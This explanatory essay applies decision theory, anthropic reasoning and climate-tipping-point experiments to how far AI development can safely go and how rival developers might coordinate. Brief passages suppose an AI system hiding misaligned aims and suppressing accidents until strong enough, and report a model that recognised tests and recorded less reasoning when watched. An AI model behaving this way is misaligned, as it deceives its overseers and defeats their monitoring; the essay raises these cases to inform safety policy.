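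People alive today would lose an average of about 40 years of life to extinction. They might lose none under an AI that took control but kept everyone healthy and prosperous, though many would still object to having no say in their future. Suppose a crossing is equally likely to lead to extinction, with L at 80, or to this comfortable captivity. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still stop at different points. Someone who sees no harm in captivity will use an average L of 40 and stop at 30, while someone who considers it as bad as extinction will use 80 and stop at 10.

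### Is a pause always reversible?

People cannot undo an extinction, but they may also find it hard to lift a pause. A common argument for caution assumes that they can lift it, and economists have questioned the same assumption in environmental policy. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims describes two opposing effects. Irreversible damage to nature favours stricter protection. But protection also brings sunk costs, and politics can make it hard to repeal, which favours a looser policy. The second effect is often larger.

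Sims reconsidered that result for cases with an avoidable tipping point, using the spread of Asian carp into Lake Michigan as an example. Sims suggests that such disputes may persist partly because people disagree about how irreversible the damage is. The result can't be applied directly to AI, because no environmental policy of this kind had to guard against human extinction.

Bostrom warns in the 2026 paper that a brief moratorium on AI could become a permanent ban. There is little experience to judge this by. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and both were available again on 1 July. So a government can reverse a withdrawal within three weeks, but that order affected only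 finished products at a single company. A halt to development lasting years would scatter research teams and create agencies and groups of voters with an interest in keeping it. Even if a pause ended on schedule, its effects would be irreversible for people who died while it lasted.

A pause can be worthwhile even if it might become permanent. In the worked example, someone who knew exactly where the edge was could stop just short of it and gain 50 on average, compared with 6.25 for someone who had to guess. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of revealing the edge and otherwise provides no information. Ignoring losses from the delay itself, its expected value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 6.25, or about 10.6. Pausing is then better than going ahead if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below 41%. If the chance of finding the edge is only 1%, that limit falls to 6.5%. Reversibility is therefore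 a much stronger argument for a pause with a research programme that could locate the edge than for one that only delays development.

### Three ways to choose

The expected-value rule needs a prior, and nobody has a well-founded one for AI. Two other rules need only the range of possible edges. The *worst-case* rule picks the level whose worst outcome is least bad. The *minimax-regret* rule picks the level with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight.

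In the example, the best choice in hindsight is to stop just short of the edge. For someone who stops at x, regret is greatest in one of two cases. If the edge is at 100, they miss out on 100 − x. If it is just below x, they lose almost x and suffer a harm of 50.

| Stopping level | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | −50 | 90 |
| 25 | −50 | 75 |
| 40 | −50 | 90 |
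| 60 | −50 | 110 |
| 100 | −50 | 150 |

The worst-case rule gives 0, and would do so even if L were 1, because any step might cross the edge. Minimax regret gives 25, the same level as expected value. They agree because the uniform prior makes the expected-value rule lead to the same equation as minimax regret, 100 − x = x + 50. With the constant hazard rate of 2%, the expected-value rule gives 0 instead.

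Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each edge is, so it is very sensitive to the top of the range. If someone argues that the edge could be as high as 200, the recommended level jumps from 25 to 75, however improbable that edge is. Optimists about AI could therefore raise the recommended level a lot just by adding a remote possibility, which would hardly change the result of the expected-value rule.

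The worst-case rule becomes unhelpful when stopping is also dangerous. Suppose that staying at 0 might let a hostile state take permanent control, a loss of 60, and that any progress removes this danger. The worst outcome is then −60 at level 0 and −50 at every other level. Under the rule, stopping is the worst choice and all other levels are equally good, including 10, where the chance of crossing is one in ten, and 100, where crossing is certain. Choosing between those levels requires at least a rough judgement about where the edge is likely to be.

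## What if the edge has already been crossed unnoticed?

The stopping rules above assume that a society knows at once when it crosses the edge, which would make every level it has reached without disaster safe. If the harm is delayed, the society may have crossed without knowing it. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the *legacy* of the past.

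### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose there is a probability p that a society crossed the edge at some known date, and that the harm from a crossing arrives at a constant rate h per year, so the average delay is 1/h years. A society that has crossed has a chance of e^(−ht) of getting through t years without a catastrophe. A society that has not crossed gets through them for certain. After t quiet years, the probability that it has crossed is therefore

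p e^(−ht) / (p e^(−ht) + 1 − p).

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) derives the same formula for the simplest case of its model of environmental tipping points. Each quiet year multiplies the odds of a past crossing by e^(−h). The table starts from a probability of 20%.

| Average delay | After 1 quiet year | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (h = 1) | 8% | 0.001% | Almost 0% |
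| 10 years (h = 0.1) | 18% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 years (h = 0.01) | 20% | 18% | 16% |

Nobody knows h for AI, which makes a long quiet period less reassuring. Suppose the average delay after a crossing is equally likely to be one year or a hundred. The probability of a past crossing is then 10% after ten quiet years and still 8% after thirty. The quiet years almost rule out a past crossing with a one-year average delay, but they are weak evidence against one with a hundred-year average delay.

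Liski and Salanié also assume that the rate is constant, to keep the mathematics manageable. If the harm always arrived after exactly ten years, the probability would stay at 20% until then and drop to zero.

### Can survivors learn from surviving?

The formula faces an objection if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to observe it. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* illustrates this objection with the Cold War before rejecting it. On this view, people cannot infer anything from having survived the Cold War, because even if nuclear war had ended humanity in 99% of possible worlds, they would still have been born in one of the others.

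*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the argument precise with an example in which a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among the histories in which people survive, only one in 11 includes an eruption. People who relied on their own record would therefore put the chance of an eruption at 1/11, which is 5.5 times too low. The paper concludes that estimates based on history deserve no confidence for events that would certainly destroy humanity.

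Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier applied similar reasoning to cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* Observers exist only on planets that have survived, so Tegmark and Bostrom used evidence that this selection could not distort, the date when the Earth formed. If disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed late, which suggests that a habitable planet suffers at most about one such disaster every billion years.

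The main critique, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), argues that survivors can learn from their survival. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance and could have seen it destroyed. The Martian can clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same history should reach the same conclusion, because what the evidence supports does not depend on whether the Earthling could have seen something else.

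How someone came to study the survivors affects what their survival is evidence for. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence that the diet is healthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Thomas argues that the supervolcano example need not resemble the first case.

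A calculation shows where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong. Suppose that people have survived 22 periods, that two of these had eruptions, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Survivors would typically find two eruptions in 22 periods if the chance were 1/2. Given survival, the number of eruptions favours 1/2 over 1/11 by about 15 to 1. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is 1/11 than if it is 1/2. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1/11 by about 5,000 to 1, so the observed frequency of 1/11 was a good guide. In Thomas's view, Ćirković and colleagues overlooked the evidence from survival itself.

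Thomas acknowledges that the argument relies on a contested view about how to reason when chance events change the number of observers. Commenters on a forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, examined how much the argument depends on that view. One commenter, Trammell, considered a yearly extinction risk that was equally likely to be 50% or 10%. In a simple version with one planet and at most two years, surviving the first year lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36% under both leading rules for such reasoning. The ordinary formula gives the same answer, just as it would if the risk were of rain in a place where it has not rained yet.

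Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that the two rules can disagree slightly when there are several planets. Both commenters ended up thinking that a real shadow would probably require people to compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history, though neither knew of anyone who had argued for that.

The delay formula therefore seems to hold even for extinction, but the evidence it draws on can still be limited. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to bound the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. They found it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

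They also tested whether selection could have distorted the result. In their simplest model of how a species becomes able to study its own past, the bounds changed by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, the few species that survived to study their past would have reached that stage unusually fast and found only a short record. Selection could ruin the estimate only if species took an almost fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to become able to study their past. Thomas argues that the estimate needs no correction even then.

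Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their bounds do not cover risks our ancestors did not face. The record for AI is much shorter. If AI had posed a constant risk for four years, with no delay between cause and harm, the standard behind the 1 in 87,000 figure would rule out only risks above 44% a year.

### Fast growth and hidden harm

So far we have assumed that the edge could have been crossed on only one date. But a society that keeps raising AI capability risks crossing it with every step, and harm from recent steps has had less time to appear. Suppose the edge is equally likely to be at any capability level from 0 to 100, harm appears an average of ten years after the crossing, and the society is now at level 20.

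| How the society reached 20 | Legacy |
|---|---|
| In one jump, 30 years ago | 1% |
| At an even pace over the past 30 years | 7% |
| At an even pace over the past year | 19% |

Guillouet and Martimort make the same comparison between two societies at the same level. Survival is good evidence that a society has not crossed the edge if it reached that level early and then barely moved, but almost no evidence if it rose there sharply and only recently.

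When a quantity grows exponentially, most of its growth is always recent. A quantity that doubles every four months added seven eighths of its present level in the past year, so the legacy in the example is again 19%. This result depends only slightly on the uniform prior, since the legacy would be 18% if the 20% were instead spread evenly over the last ten doublings.

If the risk-taking continues, the legacy, or the probability that the edge has already been crossed, may never fade. In Liski and Salanié's equations, it rises whenever new steps add more to it than time without a catastrophe removes. If a society that has not crossed faces a 1% chance of doing so each year, and catastrophe follows a crossing by ten years on average, the legacy settles at 10%. With a 5% chance each year, it settles at 50%. In both cases, the society sees no sign of a crossing before the catastrophe.

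The problem is worse still if the process is hidden. An AI system might have aims its developers would reject, but behave well until it is strong enough to pursue them successfully. The rate of harm would then stay close to zero for years before suddenly jumping. Until the jump, a society that has crossed the edge looks the same as one that has not, so a 20% probability of a past crossing is still 20% after thirty quiet years.

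A year without accidents can even be a bad sign. Suppose a safe society would have a minor AI accident in half of all years, but hidden systems would prevent such accidents to avoid attention. A year without one then doubles the odds that the edge has been crossed, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. Better evidence would have to come from something that differs between the two cases, such as a system's aims, which an inspection of its internal workings could reveal.

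### Turning back on thin ice

If a lack of visible harm cannot show that a society is safe, people have to act when they may already have crossed the edge. Liski and Salanié compare them to a skater who enjoys going further from the shore, where the ice is thinner. At some point the ice cracks, and some time later it breaks. In between, the skater can still turn back, and falling in near the shore does less damage than falling in far out. But in the model, the skater cannot tell whether the ice has cracked.

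The crack corresponds to crossing the edge. The damage that the catastrophe does may still depend on what people do before it arrives.

The model has two target levels, one for each thing the skater might know:

- **Q_E** is where to stop if the ice has certainly not cracked yet. This is the earlier stopping rule, adjusted for the delay.
- **Q_D** is where to go if the ice has certainly cracked. The gain from one more step there equals the expected harm from being a step further out when the ice breaks.

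When the skater is unsure, the expected harm from a small permanent step combines the two:

h/(h + r) × [(1 − π) × λ × D + π × D′].

Here π is the legacy and r is the discount rate. The hazard rate λ is the chance that a step cracks sound ice, D is the total damage when the ice breaks, and D′ is the extra damage from being one step further out. The first fraction discounts the harm because it comes later.

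Whether a higher legacy favours caution depends on which is larger, λD or D′. For example, let λ be 2%, D be 50, h be 0.1 and r be 0.02, so λD is 1.

| Legacy | Harm from a step if D′ = 0.2 | Harm from a step if D′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 2.50 |

Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers the case where turning back would do little to limit the damage, so Q_E is lower than Q_D. A society that starts low keeps advancing and stops for good somewhere between the two targets. It stops further out if the legacy is higher when it stops. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, because a society that has probably already triggered the catastrophe has less to lose by going on and may as well enjoy the time left. In their simulated epidemic, where the catastrophe is a breakdown of society or the health system, a planner who puts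 the economy first stops at an infection level of 50 with no legacy. The stopping level rises towards 110 as the legacy approaches certainty.

The second theorem covers the opposite case, where the damage depends strongly on how far out the society is when the catastrophe arrives. If the society has already gone beyond Q_E and the legacy is high, it should retreat first. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy falls and the society can return to its previous highest level, but it should not go beyond it. A higher legacy makes the retreat longer without changing where the society ends up. In a second simulation, the planner cares more about deaths and begins with infections at 230. The best policy starts with a complete lockdown and then lets infections rise back to 230.

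A rough calculation shows when a temporary retreat is worthwhile, if moving back and forth is quick and free. Suppose each unit of capability brings a benefit of 1 a year, and adds 50 to the damage if it is still in place when the catastrophe arrives. With an average delay of ten years, keeping the unit adds 5π a year in expected damage, where π is the legacy, so it is better to give the unit up while the legacy is above 20%. A legacy that starts at 40% takes about ten years without a catastrophe to fall to that level. If the unit adds only 5 to the damage, keeping it adds at most 0.5 a year in expected damage, and a retreat is never worthwhile.

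Societies with similar values can therefore choose opposite policies because they disagree about the legacy. Liski and Salanié suggest that this could explain the Nordic countries' responses to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, considered the virus essentially impossible to contain, and Sweden had relatively lenient rules, while Finland and Norway tried to suppress the virus early. Total excess deaths over three years were similar in these countries. The explanation fits the model, but Liski and Salanié did not measure what officials believed about the legacy or test it against other explanations.

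### When turning back is impossible

Guillouet and Martimort study a society that cannot turn back. Its past actions add up to a stock that only grows, like carbon in the air if nobody can remove it. Crossing the edge raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from zero to a fixed rate, and a catastrophe ends all further benefits, however large the stock is. The society can therefore choose only how fast to go. Three effects determine the best speed:

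- The *irreversibility effect* slows the society down while the edge may still be ahead, because each action brings it closer and nobody can undo it.
- The *pseudo-learning effect* slows it further. Survival is good news that the edge is probably still ahead, which means that there is still something to protect.
- The *end-of-support effect* speeds it up near the top of the range where the edge could be. By then the society is almost sure that it has crossed, so caution has little left to achieve.

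In one of their examples, a society has a 90% chance of having already crossed the edge at the start, and otherwise the edge lies at a known level ahead. The speed that gives the greatest immediate benefit is 2. The society should begin at 1.85, compared with 0.59 if it knew that the edge was still ahead. If it survives for about five years, the probability that it crossed at the start falls to 6%, and it should then go more slowly than a society that had known all along that the edge was ahead.

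So in this model a high legacy encourages speed early on, much as it does in Liski and Salanié's first theorem. The retreat in their second theorem cannot occur, because the stock cannot shrink and shrinking it would not reduce the damage anyway.

### Which case does AI development resemble?

Neither of these papers discusses AI, so applying them to it is an inference. If the edge has already been crossed, the best response depends on whether holding back would still reduce the damage.

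If a crossing leads to human extinction however capable or widespread AI systems are at the time, holding back afterwards achieves nothing. D′ is then close to zero, and the first theorem applies. But this supports going faster only to the extent that people believe they have already crossed. With a legacy of 20%, the expected harm from another step is only a fifth lower than if they were certain they had not crossed, so someone who thought the step far too dangerous before would still think so.

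If the damage depends on how much people have handed over to AI systems, the second theorem fits better. A society that still has manual controls for its power grid, staff who can work without AI and few systems with broad permissions might lose much less when control fails. This is most plausible for the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, where a modest shock does more damage to a weakened society. People may also be able to reduce this dependence without giving up capability, whereas in Liski and Salanié's model a single quantity determines both the benefit and the damage.

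The case for holding back is probably stronger than that model implies, for two reasons. In the model, a retreat cannot postpone the catastrophe, but in practice shutting down some AI systems might. The model also treats a past crossing as final, but a situation that looks hopeless may be recoverable with an intervention that nobody has considered yet, and a slower pace would leave more time to find it.

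The advice to resume later is harder to apply to AI. In the model, a pending catastrophe arrives at the same rate whether or not the society retreats, so a quiet retreat is evidence that none is pending. If developers switch off the systems they suspect, a quiet year shows little about what those systems would do when switched on again. It shows just as little if the systems stay on but are waiting for a better opportunity. In either case, the passage of time alone would not be a good reason to resume.

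## What happens when several actors face an edge that nobody can place?

The stopping rules so far assume that one society decides how far to go. In AI development, several companies and at least two governments decide separately, and each keeps much of the benefit of its own progress while everyone shares the danger. Whether they can stop in time depends partly on how precisely they know where the edge is.

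### One choice, two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, are approaching an edge that depends on their combined progress. Each developer earns 1 for every unit of progress it makes, and both lose 80 if the edge is crossed. Each can stop at 25 or go on to 50. The table gives A's payoff and then B's in two cases. In one, both know that the edge is at 50, and in the other, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

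| Choices | Edge known to be at 50 | Edge anywhere from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at 25 | 25, 25 | −15, −15 |
| A goes on, B stops | −30, −55 | −10, −35 |
| Both go on | −30, −30 | −30, −30 |

With a known edge, a developer that expects its rival to stop should stop too, because a payoff of 25 is better than −30. Going on makes sense only if the rival also goes on. This is a *coordination game* with two stable outcomes, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Both developers prefer the same outcome.

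With an uncertain edge, each developer does better by going on, whatever its rival does. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, because both end up with −30 when both would have had −15 if they had stopped. The edge is at 50 on average in both cases, but one developer's restraint achieves less when the edge is uncertain. Stopping at 25 lowers the chance of a crossing by 25 percentage points, which is worth 20 to the developer, but the developer loses 25 in progress.

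A little uncertainty does not have this effect. If the edge is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width W, each unit of progress inside the range adds 80/W to a developer's own expected loss. When W is at most 80, this added loss is at least as large as the developer's gain from the unit, so stopping at the near end of the range is stable. If the loss were ten times as large, stopping there would be stable for ranges up to ten times as wide.

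Even if the actors know where the edge is, they still have to trust each other to stop. In the example, A should stop only if it thinks B is at least 31% likely to stop. If A would lose a further 40 by falling behind B, as a state might fear, the threshold rises to 54%.

### Poker chips and a spinning wheel

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

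Eight of ten groups succeeded when the players knew that they needed 150 chips, and all ten succeeded when the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. A player who bought nothing instead of a fair share of 15 chips would have saved only €5.25, less than the smallest possible loss.

Cooperation collapsed when the required number of chips could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The average group bought 77, and only one group had any chance of avoiding the loss, at 7%. When the loss was also uncertain, three groups had a chance, ranging from 9% to 20%. A spinning wheel then picked the required number, and all four of these groups fell short.

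Talking did not help these groups. When only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed an average target of 166 chips and their pledges added up to about 158, but 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. Two of those groups still failed, each because a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) investigated how wide the range of possible tipping points must be for cooperation to break down. Buying one fewer expensive chip saves a player €0.95 but raises the expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. The saving equals the added expected loss when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

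| Chips required | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The break falls between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same groups, so they are not independent confirmation.

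An uncertain threshold is still better than none, because groups buy more chips when they face one. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) report in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* that groups bought an average of 49 chips when there was no threshold. An uncertain threshold raised the average to 77, which was too few to avoid the loss.

### Warnings in the middle of the game

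Better measurements might narrow the range of places the edge could be while development is under way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of narrowing the range partway through a game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

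| What the group knew | Average total | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

Only the narrower warning raised contributions significantly. The rise in the chance of success from 42% to 61% could have been luck, because each condition had just ten groups. The last column also understates the warnings' effect. A total of $100 has a 42% chance of being enough if the threshold can be anywhere up to $240, but only a 22% chance if it lies between $84 and $156.

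Groups with the narrow warning could have ruled out disaster by reaching $132, or $22 per member, but only a fifth of them did. Most aimed for $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster.

A warning may also reveal that the edge is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) reports a similar game played in groups of five by 750 adults recruited online. Some groups spent five rounds expecting a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

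Both warnings raised contributions sharply, but only 28% and 36% of the warned groups reached 150 tokens, compared with 28% of groups that had expected a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start. Part of the reason is that a group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one with fewer than 50 at half-time could no longer reach 150. The target was also hard to reach because it required three quarters of all the players' tokens. Even among groups that knew from the beginning that they needed exactly 150, only 64% reached it.

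### From poker chips to AI companies

The players in these games were mostly students and stood to lose about the price of a restaurant meal. Age and setting probably matter little, since adults who played online, with an average age of 40, behaved much as the theory predicted. The size of the stakes matters more, because players can cooperate under wider uncertainty when they have more to lose. If crossing the edge means extinction, and a developer values that loss accordingly, it would stop for its own sake even if the edge could lie anywhere in an enormous range. A developer that goes on must therefore believe that the edge is far away, that the loss would be smaller, or that a rival will cross anyway.

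The number of rounds matters too. Barrett and Dannenberg's players decided once, and almost none of their groups had a chance of avoiding the edge when the range was wide. In the ten-round game, groups facing a wide range had a 42% chance. AI developers also make many decisions and can respond to one another, which is somewhat encouraging, but they conceal much of what they do, whereas the players saw every contribution.

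In theory, players with a wide range will contribute nothing, but they consistently contribute something. Some AI companies have also made voluntary sacrifices. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. But the 77 chips show that voluntary sacrifices can fall far short of what safety requires.

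Hurlstone and colleagues warn that the numbers in such games are extremely difficult to match to those in climate policy. Matching them to AI is even harder, because nobody can say how wide the range of possible edges is or what share of its resources a developer would have to give up.

### When players can settle on caution

Diekert is more hopeful about an edge that nobody can place. When several users share the reservoir, they too can settle on raising their total use once or not at all, provided that a small overshoot does as much damage as a large one. If the present level is valuable enough, staying there is stable, because a user who took more would gain a little but risk losing everything from then on.

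An example shows what competition changes. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 100, the users know that 40 is safe, benefits are proportional to use, and a benefit next year is worth 95% of the same benefit today. Solving the model's equations gives the following:

| Number of users | Level after the one increase | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 19% |
| 2 | 53 | 22% |
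| 10 | 66 | 43% |

Ten users go further because each keeps all of their own increase in the first year, while all ten share the risk. But they do stop, and from any safe level above about 60 they need not move at all.

The result differs from the poker-chip games mainly because Diekert's users are safe if they do nothing, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups faced certain disaster unless they paid to avoid it. AI developers are like Diekert's users only if halting at today's level would be safe. If it wouldn't be, safety requires sacrifices, and the poker-chip games are the better guide.

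Diekert's model has a second stable outcome, in which everyone expects the others to take as much as they can and does the same. Diekert cites a laboratory study in which players failed to settle on the cautious outcome, though it was unclear whether they could talk to each other. In the model, a user who pushes ahead has an advantage for one year, after which all users share the higher level equally. A developer or state in the AI race that expects a lasting lead has a stronger reason to push ahead.

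### The most optimistic actor sets the pace

In Diekert's model, all users have the same beliefs about the threshold, and in each of the experiments everyone in a group knew the same range. AI developers disagree about where the edge is, so the one with the highest estimate goes furthest.

Suppose any single developer can cross the edge for everyone. The edge is at 50, and each developer's estimate of it is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. Each stops 10 short of its own estimate. A single developer then has a 16% chance of crossing, but with ten developers the chance that at least one crosses is 82%. Each would have to stop 21 short to bring this back to 16%. The effect is weaker if their errors are similar, for instance because they all rely on the same tests.

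A developer could guard against overestimating its distance from the edge by treating its rivals' restraint as evidence. If nine others have stopped, the tenth has probably overestimated the distance. Competition instead encourages cautious developers to conclude that they should catch up with the bold one. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that even if every company agrees that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to go first. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI says it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a rule, the least cautious company can lower the standard for the others.

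### Agreeing on a line that is not the edge

Actors who cannot agree on where the edge is may still agree on where to stop. In the two-developer example with an uncertain edge, the best joint choice is for both to stay at 0. Either developer would gain 10 on average by going to 50 instead, so a penalty slightly above 10 is enough to deter this, even though each would lose 80 if the edge were crossed. A smaller penalty would be enough to enforce a limit of 10 or 20. The developers need to agree only on the limit, the penalty and a way to detect a breach.

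An agreed target may achieve little without a penalty for missing it, since the students with an uncertain threshold also proposed targets and then ignored them. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend treaties that give countries an incentive to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so each country wanted to join as long as the others did.

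Intermediate targets can also help. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which a target halfway through the game modestly raised the chance of reaching the final one. But their own groups preferred $120 to $132, which suggests that people who bargain over where to draw a line tend to put it in the middle of the range, where the danger is still large.

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly choose their line by something other than an estimate of the edge:

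- **What developers can monitor.** OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first capability threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor a model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring each threshold requires.
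- **How fast safety work advances.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for capabilities to grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. This sets a speed and leaves the stopping point open.
- **A kind of system.** Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8: How to not build AGI*, proposes a way to prevent the construction of artificial general intelligence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Representative Casar would ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

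Rivals can coordinate around a line only if they can tell when someone has crossed it. "Too powerful to control" describes the danger directly, but two companies could argue for months about whether a model fits the description. Perplexity, the prediction score that OpenAI proposes as the main measure of capability, is much easier to compare, though its connection to danger is looser. OpenAI has published its own scores over time to help establish a shared measure, but it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

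The first threshold may be close, and if it depends on reliable monitoring, some developers may be past it before they have agreed where it is. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of its tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

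Between states, enforcement is the harder part. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, because each believes it has to outdo the other. Trager proposes an international body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Such a body could give both countries a common line and a common way to measure it, but it would still need a way to make crossing the line worse for a country than staying behind it.
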